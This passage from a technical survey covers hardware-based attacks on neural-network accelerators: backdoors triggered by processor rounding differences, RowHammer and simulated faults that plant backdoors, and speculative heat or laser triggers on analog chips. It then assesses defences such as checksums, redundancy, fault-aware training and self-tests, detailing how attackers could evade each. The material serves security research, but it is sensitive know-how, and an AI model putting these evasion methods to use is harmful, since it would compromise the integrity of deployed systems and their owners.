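Processors round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can slightly change the total. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding the squares of 10,000 numbers, each equal to 0.01. The exact answer is 1, but an Nvidia A100 processor gives about 0.99999994 and an H100 gives 0.99999905.

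Such differences change a classifier's answer only when its two highest scores are almost equal. Suppose one processor calculates 0.7000002 for "cat" and 0.7000000 for "dog", while another calculates 0.6999999 and 0.7000001. The same network then answers "cat" on the first processor and "dog" on the second.

The attacker picks an image and adjusts a finished network until that image is almost tied between two classes. If $y_{(1)}$ and $y_{(2)}$ are the two highest scores, $t$ is the correct class and $\bar\theta$ stands for the original weights, the adjustment minimises

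$$\alpha\,(y_{(1)}-y_{(2)})+\beta\,\max\Big(\max_{i\ne t}y_i-y_t,\,0\Big)+\gamma\,\lVert\theta-\bar\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term narrows the correct class's lead, the second keeps that class ranked first, and the third keeps the weights close to their original values so that other images still get the same answers.

A near tie may not be enough, because both processors may still favour the same class. Rounding differences also provide no useful gradient, so the attacker has to search by trial. In each round, the attack creates 256 variants of the network and looks for one on which the processors disagree. Half the variants have five flipped bits in their weights. The others rearrange the weights so that the exact result stays the same but the additions happen in a different order:

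$$W_1W_2=(W_1P)(P^{-1}W_2)$$

Here $P$ is a permutation matrix, which shuffles the columns of $W_1$ and makes the matching change to the rows of $W_2$.

Möller and colleagues tested three ImageNet classifiers on five Nvidia processor configurations. The attack succeeded at least 94% of the time for every pair of configurations, except for one network on an A100 and a partitioned A100, which computed identical results. The median altered network kept 99.8% of its original accuracy. For one of the classifiers, creating the near tie alone succeeded in 56% of cases, and adding the search for variants raised this to 96%. The attack could also make one configuration give a wrong answer while all the others stayed correct, which succeeded 64% to 99% of the time.

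The attacker has to choose the images in advance, and the success rate falls as more are added. It was above 50% for up to four images, but the attack was ineffective on larger sets. The attacker also can't choose which wrong label the model gives, whereas LATCH can send almost any image to a chosen class. But the attacker doesn't have to go near the device. If a company tested a model on one type of processor and used it on another, engineers who reran a misclassified image on the test machine would get the right answer. Inspecting the image wouldn't reveal the attack either, because it is an ordinary photograph.

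These backdoors often stop working when the owner changes the model. One step of further training on clean images removed at least 94% of them, and switching to lower numerical precision removed 75% to 90%. Noise in the image also helps against them once it exceeds about 1,000 times the smallest step that the number format can represent, which is about 0.0001 for a pixel value near 1.

### Faults that plant the backdoor

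Earlier studies used faults to plant a backdoor during training and an altered image to trigger it later. *FooBaR* (2021) simulated this in a small network with three hidden layers. It forced chosen neurons to output zero for half of the target class's training images, so the network learned to associate those zeros with that class. A constraint solver then constructed images that make the same neurons output zero.

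*On the Feasibility of Training-time Trojan Attacks through Hardware-based Faults in Memory* (Cai, Zhang and Yao, HOST 2022) considers a victim who trains on clean data on a shared cloud machine. The attacker uses RowHammer to flip bits in the feature maps of images from the target class. Because training uses floating-point numbers, the effect depends on which bit is flipped. Flipping the highest exponent bit would turn 0.5 into about $1.7\times10^{38}$ and ruin the training, while flipping the lowest would at most double a value, so the researchers chose a bit in between.

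The researchers faulted the feature map of one image in each training batch of 64. After training, the attacker queries the network to find a patch that activates the backdoor and covers about 1% of the image. The patches worked at least 99.9% of the time in five combinations of network and dataset, while a patch derived from an unfaulted network worked less than 25% of the time. The researchers simulated the bit flips, but they profiled real memory modules to see which flips were realistic. In *DeepVenom*, Cai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues extended the idea to the weights, where temporary faults during training leave a lasting backdoor.

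In *DeepBaR*, Martínez-Mejía, Solano and colleagues (2024) applied FooBaR's idea to much larger image classifiers. They trained a finished network further while forcing all the outputs of one layer to zero for 90% of the target class's images. If a late layer outputs only zeros, the rest of the network receives the same input for every image, so it always gives the same answer. The faulty training makes that answer the target class. The attacker then makes barely visible changes to an image until the layer's outputs approach zero.

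The attack worked on 98.3% of images for the network VGG-19, but on only about 7% when the faults were in an early layer. For ResNet-50, the results table gives 97.94% while the text gives 82.25%. DenseNet-121 chose the attacker's label for 88.94% of images, but never with more than 10% confidence. This may be because the faults were in its final activation layer, where zeros leave the classifier with only its bias terms. The researchers simulated all the faults in software, so the results don't show that an attacker could time so many real faults during training.

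#### Fitting the backdoor to one memory module

Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ROBBIN*, planted backdoors in trained networks while they were running on real hardware. Their attacker shares a computer with the victim and uses RowHammer to flip bits in the network's weights. The bits that flip differ from one memory module to another, even among modules of the same type. Earlier attacks chose the ideal bits first and treated any other flips as side effects. On one module, an earlier method designed to flip a single bit also flipped bits the attacker had not chosen, which lowered the network's clean accuracy from about 90% to 64.2%.

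ROBBIN starts with a map of the bits that can be flipped in a particular memory module. It then searches for a way to place the weights in memory so that all the resulting flips together create the backdoor. On three modules from different manufacturers, the attack success rate was close to 90% or higher, with clean accuracy above 83%.

The attack still needs a patch that covers about a tenth of the image. On one of the networks, the patch fooled the 8-bit versions on 62% of test images and the 32-bit versions on 49% without any flipped bits, so RowHammer accounts for only part of the success rate. Reloading the model from disk restores the correct weights, so an inspector who loads a fresh copy will find nothing.

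### What might change on an analog accelerator

An attacker might also tailor a backdoor to the irregularities of an analog chip. None of the studies above tested this, so it remains conjecture.

The two Nvidia results differ by less than one part in a million, while analog cells can deviate from their programmed values by around 1%. A backdoor that relies on rounding would probably fail on an analog chip, because noise would determine which of two nearly equal scores is higher. But larger deviations would also let the attacker leave a larger gap between the scores. A chosen image could then be classified correctly on a digital test machine and incorrectly on the analog chip.

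*Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* provides some indirect support. It shows that compressing a network's weights can reliably activate a hidden backdoor while the full-precision version stays accurate, and it derives compression thresholds below which such attacks cannot succeed. Programming weights onto a crossbar also changes them, but the errors vary from chip to chip, unlike the changes from compression, which are the same every time.

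A change that affects all the cells in the same way, such as heat, would be a more predictable trigger. Suppose that, for the chosen image, the crossbar contributes 10 to the correct class's lead and a digital constant subtracts 9.5, leaving a lead of 0.5. If heat lowers every current by 10%, the crossbar contributes only 9, and the correct class trails by 0.5. Without the constant, heat would reduce both scores by the same percentage and leave their order unchanged.

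The table shows how random noise would affect this backdoor, assuming that the noise follows a normal distribution.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Wrong answer at normal temperature | Wrong answer when heated |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | Almost never | Almost always |
| 0.2 | 0.6% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 84% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 69% |

With more noise, the backdoor fails more often when triggered and appears more often in ordinary tests. The attacker could widen the gap between normal and triggering conditions, but would then need more heat. In PHANTOM's temperature model, fully conducting cells lose 10% of their conductance when the temperature rises by 20 K, and the paper's proposed alarm would sound only at 25 K. A tenant who had also supplied the victim's model might therefore cause a chosen error without setting off the alarm. Hot weather could also trigger the error by accident.

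An attacker who can measure one particular chip could fit the backdoor to that chip's errors, as ROBBIN does with memory modules. Tests on other chips would not reveal the backdoor. Rewriting the weights would produce new programming errors and might disable it, but permanently stuck cells could still serve as a trigger.

LATCH might be less sensitive to noise, because once a laser adds enough current to a column, the ADC outputs its highest code and further current makes no difference. Aiming and timing would be harder. In the 8-bit design described earlier, each result takes eight input cycles and four columns, so the pulse would have to cover all of them to push the whole value to its maximum. A wide laser spot would also change neighbouring channels, but the attacker could train the network to respond to that wider pattern. If the laser permanently changed the cells instead, the trigger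 might stay on for later images, and an owner would soon notice that the chip kept giving the same answer.

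## Defences that cover more than one attack

Temperature alarms, write verification, supply monitoring and layout inspection each check for one kind of cause. Other defences deal with the resulting error, a wrong weight or a wrong sum, so the same defence may help against heat, lasers, glitches and some Trojans. Engineers developed most of these methods to cope with wear and imperfect manufacture, and usually tested them on faults at random positions. An attacker who knows the defence can choose the faults it handles worst, so a good result against random faults is weak evidence of security.

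### Moving important weights to better cells

Chowdhury and colleagues designed ARMOR-IMC to decide where on the chip each part of a network should go. The method has four steps:

1. Flip 50% to 90% of the bits in one tile at a time, and rank the tiles by how much accuracy the network loses.
2. Compare the weights on the faulty chip with a clean copy, and find the tile with the largest average error.
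3. Among tiles of the same size in the same layer, find the one whose faults do the least harm.
4. Swap the contents of the two tiles, so that the less important weights end up in the bad cells.

The swap happens before the chip starts work and adds no crossbars or operations. The 6.5% power overhead reported in the paper comes from a separate mechanism that hides the chip's power consumption from eavesdroppers.

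In the simulated digit classifier, the swap helped most in the last layer. With 90% of the bits in a tile flipped, it raised accuracy from 17% to 34%. The baseline was 69%, so this falls short of the "near-baseline accuracy" claimed in the abstract. In the second layer, swapping at a 50% flip rate lowered accuracy from 61% to 58%, because the faulty tile was at the edge of the layer and few other tiles were the same size.

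The paper's attacker is a supply-chain insider who causes defects during manufacture, but the simulations only flip random bits. The last layer has three tiles, so an insider who damaged all of them would leave no good tile for that layer's weights. Someone who heats the chip or fires a laser at it after the swap can damage the new location too. An attacker could also use the ranking from step 1 to choose which tiles to target.

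### Copies and spare columns

Triple modular redundancy runs the same calculation on three copies of the hardware and takes a vote. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, at least two are wrong only 2.8% of the time. If each is wrong half the time, at least two are also wrong half the time, so the extra copies don't help. Analog outputs rarely match exactly, so the chip would have to take the middle value instead of a vote, such as 50 for outputs of 50, 51 and 38.

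Three copies need 200% more cells, but designers can save space by copying only the most sensitive part. Sorrentino and colleagues describe a design for spiking networks that triples only the output layer. For the other layers, it relies on fault detection and on dropout, a training method that switches off random neurons so that the network learns not to depend on any one of them. They based the design on large fault-injection experiments, not on tests against an attacker.

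Another option is to replace a defective column with a spare. According to *Improving DNN Fault Tolerance using Weight Pruning and Differential Crossbar Mapping* (2021), this takes considerable area and complicates the surrounding circuits.

Heat can defeat redundancy by shifting all the copies in the same direction. A Trojan in the shared design or a backdoor in a poisoned network is present in every copy.

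### Training with simulated faults

Fault-aware training teaches the network to tolerate bad cells. Joksas and colleagues set a different random 20% of the simulated memristors to their lowest conductance at each training step. The network learns not to rely heavily on any particular cell, which helps when the faults on a real chip are in other places. The method takes extra training time but needs no extra hardware, and the same trained network can be used on every chip. The assumed fault rate need not be accurate. When 10% of the cells were stuck, networks trained for 20% did better than networks trained for 10%.

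Retraining can also fit a network to one particular chip. The developer maps the chip's stuck cells, fixes those weights at their faulty values and trains the others to compensate. *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025) reports that retraining with 10% faulty devices cut the network's loss from about 0.34 to 0.086. *FARe* (2024) trains graph neural networks, which process data about connected items, on simulated crossbars with 1% to 5% of cells stuck, and its training accuracy converged to that of fault-free hardware. *Resistive Neural Hardware Accelerators* notes that retraining from a fault map takes a lot of computation. A manufacturer would have to repeat it for every chip, and the map goes out of date as soon as an attacker adds new faults.

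None of these tests involves an attacker who chooses the faults. Joksas and colleagues tested against altered inputs, but their attacker assumed perfect hardware. EFI, the weight attack described earlier, is a harder test, and it succeeded against networks trained to tolerate normal ReRAM variation. Such training makes random damage less harmful, but an attacker can still search for and find combinations of errors that cause harm.

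### Checksums on the column sums

A checksum lets the chip check a multiplication while it runs. The designer adds a column in which each cell holds the sum of the weights in its row. For any input, the output of the added column should then equal the sum of the other outputs:

$$\sum_j y_j=\sum_j\sum_i x_i w_{ij}=\sum_i x_i\Big(\sum_j w_{ij}\Big)$$

Here is an example with two rows and three ordinary columns:

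| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Added column |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Row 1, input 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Row 2, input 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 11 |
| Output | 16 | 15 | 21 | 52 |

The three outputs add up to 52, which matches the added column. If a fault lowers the weight of 6 to 3, the second output falls to 9 and the total to 46, so the check fails. It would also fail if a laser added current to one column or a Trojan cut off one ADC, because the check covers everything between the row voltages and the digital outputs.

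The added column needs more precision than the others. The sum of 128 eight-bit weights can take 15 bits, which requires eight 2-bit cells instead of the usual four. *Fault-Tolerant Dot-Product Engines* (2017) describes a check that needs fewer cells because it only makes every correct total even. It catches an error of 1, which makes the total odd, but misses an error of 2, which leaves the total even.

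One added column can detect an error but not locate it. *Error Detection and Correction Codes for Safe In-Memory Computations* (Parrini, Soliman and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses two sets of checks. The first adds up the columns within each crossbar. The second uses a spare crossbar to add up same-numbered columns across a group of crossbars. If the checks for crossbar 2 and for column 5 both fail, the error is probably in column 5 of crossbar 2, and digital logic adds the missing amount to that output. If several columns in several crossbars are wrong, the chip repeats the calculation.

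Parrini and colleagues simulated random errors in the column outputs of ResNet20, an image classifier, with 4-bit weights. The table gives its accuracy for ReRAM and for cells made from ferroelectric transistors, as a percentage of the fault-free accuracy.

| Protection | Extra cells | Ferroelectric cells | ReRAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | None | 12.5% | 64.1% |
| Three copies with a vote | 200% | 15.2% | 84.8% |
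| Checksums on three of the four weight bits | 78–162% | 91.6% | 91.3% |
| Checksums on all four bits | 112–225% | 98.8% | 95.8% |

These figures are comparable because all the methods were tested with the same simulated errors. Checksums did better than three copies, but the version with the most overhead also used more cells. A version with less overhead, which protects three bits in groups of 12 crossbars, needed less than half the extra area of three copies. It added less than 40% to the delay with ferroelectric cells and less than 75% with ReRAM. The abstract gives only the lower limit.

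The simulated errors also suited the method because they changed with every calculation, so a repeat could succeed. If an attacker leaves persistent faults in several columns of several crossbars, each repeat is likely to fail in the same way, and the chip may lose a lot of time on retries.

Some attacks would pass the check. In the example, an attacker could lower the weight of 6 to 3 and raise the weight of 3 in the same row to 6. The outputs become 16, 9 and 27, which still add up to 52. Two opposite changes of equal size in one row cancel for every input, so the check would never detect them. Heat that lowers every conductance by 10% reduces both sides of the comparison to 46.8, so they still match. A chip that kept its checksum weights in digital memory would detect this, but it would have to do part of the multiplication digitally. The simulations by Parrini and colleagues include neither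 case.

### Why noise leaves room for small errors

On a real analog chip, the two sides of a checksum almost never match exactly, so the chip must ignore small differences to avoid constant alarms. *On the Height Profile of Analog Error-Correcting Codes* (Roth, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates tolerable noise of at most $\delta$ in each output from larger errors that the code should catch, and derives how far apart the limits for noise and errors must be.

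For one added column, the reasoning is short. If there are $n$ columns including the added one, noise alone can make the two sides differ by up to $n\delta$, so the alarm can only sound above that. But noise can also hide part of a real error $e$, leaving a difference of only $e-n\delta$. The chip is certain to catch the error only if

$$e-n\delta>n\delta\qquad\text{or}\qquad e>2n\delta$$

With 128 ordinary columns and one added column, $2n$ is 258. If the noise can reach one ADC step, the chip is guaranteed to catch an error only if it exceeds 258 steps. An 8-bit ADC has only 256 output codes, so an error in a single output cannot be that large.

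Adding more columns lowers the threshold for detecting a single error. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Lower Bounds on The Single-Error Detection Threshold for Analog Error-Correcting Codes*, proved that when the number of ordinary columns $k$ is a multiple of the number of added columns $r$, the lowest threshold any linear code can achieve is $2(k/r+1)\delta$.

| Added columns for 128 ordinary ones | Extra columns | Errors certain to be caught |
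|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.8% | Above 258δ |
| 8 | 6.3% | Above 34δ |
| 16 | 12.5% | Above 18δ |

These limits assume the worst possible noise. Random noise partly cancels, so a practical threshold could be lower. If the noise in each of 129 columns has a standard deviation of one step, the difference between the two sides has a standard deviation of about 11. An alarm set at three standard deviations, or about 34 steps, would catch most errors well above that size. It would also go off falsely about once in 370 multiplications, which is far too often for a network that does thousands per image.

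*V-ABFT* (2026) describes the same problem in digital processors, where rounding makes the two sides differ slightly. But rounding errors are usually tiny compared with a harmful bit flip, so a threshold is much easier to set.

An attacker can keep errors below the threshold. As described earlier, pushing 128 cells in a column the same way produces an error about 11 times as large as the typical random one. That could ruin an output and still be well below the guaranteed limit for eight added columns. Yan, Hu and Shi searched for the most harmful small errors, but nobody appears to have repeated their search with the added requirement that the checksums pass. An attacker might also warm a chip slightly to make it noisier, so that its owner raises the threshold to stop the false alarms.

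### Tests with chosen inputs

A chip can also check itself by processing an input whose correct result is known in advance. In *Online Soft Error Tolerance in ReRAM Crossbars for Deep Learning Accelerators* (Khezeli, Zarandi and Cheshmikhani, 2024), the chip applies the highest voltage to every row before each multiplication and compares the last four bits of each ADC output with stored values. It reprograms any column whose output doesn't match. In simulations with random faults, three image classifiers came close to their fault-free accuracy.

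They compared the cost with that of earlier checksum methods for a crossbar of 128 by 128 cells:

| Method | Area (µm²) | Delay (ns) | Power (mW) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Checksum with majority vote | 15,830 | 2.2 | 18.4 |
| Checksum with Hamming code | 13,954 | 3.0 | 11.8 |
| Block code | 29,593 | 7.0 | 15.0 |
| Test input and reprogramming | 2,161 | 20.2 | 0.7 |

The test method is about seven times smaller than the majority-vote checksum but nine times slower. Its area grows faster with crossbar size, so its area advantage falls from about 15 times at 64 by 64 cells to less than four times at 256 by 256. The power figure seems to cover only the comparison circuit and the reprogramming. An extra test cycle also adds ADC conversions, about 12.5% more in a design that uses eight cycles per input.

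An attacker who knows the method can get around it in several ways. Because the chip compares only four bits, it cannot distinguish outputs that differ by 16, such as 37 and 21. The test also puts equal voltages on all rows, so it misses changes to two cells in the same column that cancel out. It would also miss a laser pulse that arrives between the test and the real input. The attacker could also damage the chip by repeatedly disturbing the test to force repairs. Khezeli and colleagues say a typical ReRAM cell lasts up to a million write cycles, so a thousand forced rewrites per second could wear out a column in about 17 minutes.

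Combining this test with a checksum column would catch more changes, since the test checks the sum of each column's weights and the checksum column checks the sum of each row's. But an attacker could still evade both by choosing four cells at the corners of a rectangle, then raising two opposite corners and lowering the other two by the same amount, which leaves every row and column sum unchanged.

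#### Testing the whole network

Functional tests send a chosen image through every layer and examine the final output. Ahmed and Tahoori (2023), in *One-Shot Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks Based on Distribution Shift Detection*, need only one image. They adjust it until the scores the intact network gives the different classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Later, the chip processes the same image, and the test measures how far the scores have moved. For normally distributed scores with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, that distance is

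$$D=\tfrac12\left(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\ln\sigma^2\right)$$

For an intact network, $D$ is near zero. If faults shift the mean to 0.2 and the variance to 1.21, $D$ is about 0.03. The test reports a fault if $D$ exceeds a threshold. Ahmed and Tahoori report that the method caught 100% of the faults they simulated, in networks of up to 201 layers. The test data take up only 0.0123 megabytes.

They simulated device faults and variations, not an attacker who knows the test image. The mean and variance don't depend on which class has which score, so $D$ would stay the same if an attacker made the network swap its scores for "stop sign" and "speed limit". They also assume that the ADCs work correctly, so the results don't cover a disturbed or malicious converter.

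Other functional tests use several images, and some use a backdoor to detect faults. The developer trains the network to give a known answer to specially marked images, and the chip reports an error if faults in the cells change that answer. Chen and Chakrabarty (2021) propose such a check in *On-line Functional Testing of Memristor-mapped Deep Neural Networks using Backdoored Checksums*. Ahmed and Tahoori object that such methods need extra training and many stored images.

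Serlis, Xun and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Testing of a RRAM-based AI Accelerator Core*, criticise functional tests for relying on abstract and unrealistic fault models. They instead simulated electrical defects in a column of eight cells and looked for inputs that reveal them. Their tests also missed some defects, such as a short circuit on the line that controls a cell's transistor, which never changed the result because the chip drives that line strongly during inference. Such a fault may be harmless during inference but still cause problems when the chip writes to the cell.

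### A test against an informed attacker

*BARE-AI* (2026) uses built-in performance monitors to detect flipped bits in AI hardware. It is one of the few fault detectors tested against attackers who know how it works. The simulated attackers knew which features the detector uses, and chose both the bits and the inputs to keep those features close to normal. The detector still caught the attacks with at least 93.8% accuracy. It checks at random times and calibrates its threshold separately for each device and model, so an attacker can't rely on measurements from another device.

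The evidence concerns bit flips, which are larger and easier to detect than many analog shifts. No one seems to have published a similar test on an analog chip, but secret thresholds and random timing should suit analog chips because each chip already has its own pattern of errors.

*SANAI* (2026) uses a key in another way to protect a detector. A secret number on the chip determines how the chip calculates 14 check bits for each block of 16 weights. These bits replace the lowest bits of 14 of the weights, so the method needs no extra memory. An attacker who can change the weights but can't read the secret number doesn't know which check bits would match. But the chip has to check the exact value of each weight as it moves from memory to the arithmetic circuits. In an analog accelerator the weights stay in memory, and reading them out for checking would lose part of the benefit of in-memory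 computing.

### Hiding and marking the weights

Analog accelerators keep their weights when the power is off, so a thief could copy the network from a stolen chip. In *Integrated Security Mechanisms for Weight Protection in Memristive Crossbar Arrays*, Rahman and Burleson (2025) propose storing the rows of weights in a secret order. A circuit with the right key sends each input to the correct row. Suppose a column holds weights of 5 and 1 for inputs of 3 and 2. The correct weighted sum is 17, but a thief who copies the cells and assumes the wrong order gets 13.

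For an array of 128 by 128 cells, the circuit adds 2.34% to the number of transistors and has about $2^{109}$ possible keys. That number is consistent with 42 groups of three rows, each with six possible orders, because $6^{42}$ is about $2^{109}$. If the groups are fixed and known, an attacker who could compare a copy with the real chip might be able to solve one group at a time, because each group adds separately to the column's sum. That would take at most 252 attempts, six for each group.

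Rahman and Burleson report 5.5% more delay, 9.8% more power and an 8.8% drop in column current in an array of 256 by 128 cells. In an analog chip the column current is the result, so the ADC would need recalibration to account for the drop. They used made-up weights and did not simulate an attack or the effect on accuracy.

The secret order does almost nothing against blind corruption, because heat, a voltage glitch or a randomly aimed laser damages the same number of cells whatever their order, and the same weights still add up in each column. The secret order could hinder an attacker who wants to change one particular weight, but the columns stay in place, so the attacker could still target a chosen output.

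Shuffling rows in a secret order may also interfere with fault tolerance. *Defects Mitigation in Resistive Crossbars for Analog Vector Matrix Multiplication* (2019) also shuffles rows, but chooses the order to reduce the harm from defective cells. A random secret order would put some important weights in defective cells, while an order based on the defects would be easier to guess for an attacker who can map them.

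Rahman and Burleson also add two watermark columns with known patterns, which let an owner prove that a stolen copy is theirs. The columns could serve as a simple tamper alarm too, because heat across the whole array would change their currents. But a laser that hits one random column out of 130 would miss both of them 98% of the time.

Other protections against theft can create new ways to cause damage. Zou, Du and Kvatinsky (2022), in *Review of Security Techniques for Memristor Computing Systems*, describe a chip designed to use a high read voltage, so that its weights drift and its accuracy collapses after a limited number of queries. Only an authorised user can restore the weights. This stops a thief from collecting enough answers to train a copy, but anyone who can send queries could disable the network for its owner by sending enough of them.

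Another proposed defence is to encrypt only the most important weights, about 20 per layer in one large image classifier, which makes a stolen copy useless. The chip has to decrypt the weights before it computes, so they are exposed while it runs. Encryption protects against theft, but it doesn't stop a fault from changing the weights, and the method shows that an attacker would need to find only a few of them.

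### Checking the data and removing backdoors

None of the fault detectors above would catch a backdoor that came from poisoned data. They compare the chip with the network its owner intended to load, and that network already contains the backdoor. The owner has to check the training data or the network itself, preferably before programming the chip.

Provenance checks record where each training example came from and store a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The work is mostly record-keeping. Hashes reveal tampering after collection but not an image that was malicious when its contributor submitted it. If 100 images with a yellow square all came from one account, though, the records let the developer remove everything from that account and train again. Provenance checks don't protect a company that buys a finished network from a dishonest supplier.

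Backdoor scanners examine the finished network. Neural Cleanse, described earlier, needs gradients, which software can calculate but an analog chip doesn't provide. STRIP needs only the network's outputs for blended images, so it could run on the chip itself, though it would require several extra inferences per image. The chip's noise would make those outputs vary, so the owner would have to set STRIP's detection threshold on the chip rather than in software. Both methods can miss a backdoor like LATCH, whose trigger never appears in the input.

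Pruning removes neurons that rarely respond to clean images, because a backdoor often relies on them. The weight-editing version of LATCH looks vulnerable to pruning, since it creates a neuron that normally receives no signal. An attacker who expects pruning can train the backdoor into neurons that the network also needs for clean images, so removing them lowers accuracy.

Retraining on clean data can weaken a backdoor without the defender having to identify it. How well this works depends heavily on the attack. Retraining removed nearly all the processor-dependent backdoors described earlier, but some backdoors in spiking networks survived.

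| Defence | What it needs | Before programming | On the finished chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance checks | Records for each example | Yes | Only for chips that keep learning |
| Neural Cleanse | Exact gradients | Yes | Only through a software copy |
| STRIP | Class scores for blended images | Yes | Yes, with a threshold set for that chip |
| Pruning | Each neuron's response to clean images | Yes | Possible if digital logic can ignore a column |
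| Retraining | Gradients and control of the weights | Yes | Only if the cells can still be rewritten |

The studies of analog hardware cited here don't test any of these defences. Scanning the model before programming it onto the chip is the easiest option, but it could miss a backdoor that appears only with a particular chip's errors. An owner could estimate the chip's real conductances, as Lammie and colleagues did for an attack, and run Neural Cleanse on a software copy that uses them.

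Developers who already retrain a network to tolerate hardware noise could use only trusted images for that step, which might weaken a backdoor with little extra effort. They should scan the network again afterwards in case a backdoor survived. If they find a backdoor only after selling the devices, and the cells can no longer be rewritten, configuring the digital logic to ignore the affected columns may be the only alternative to a recall.
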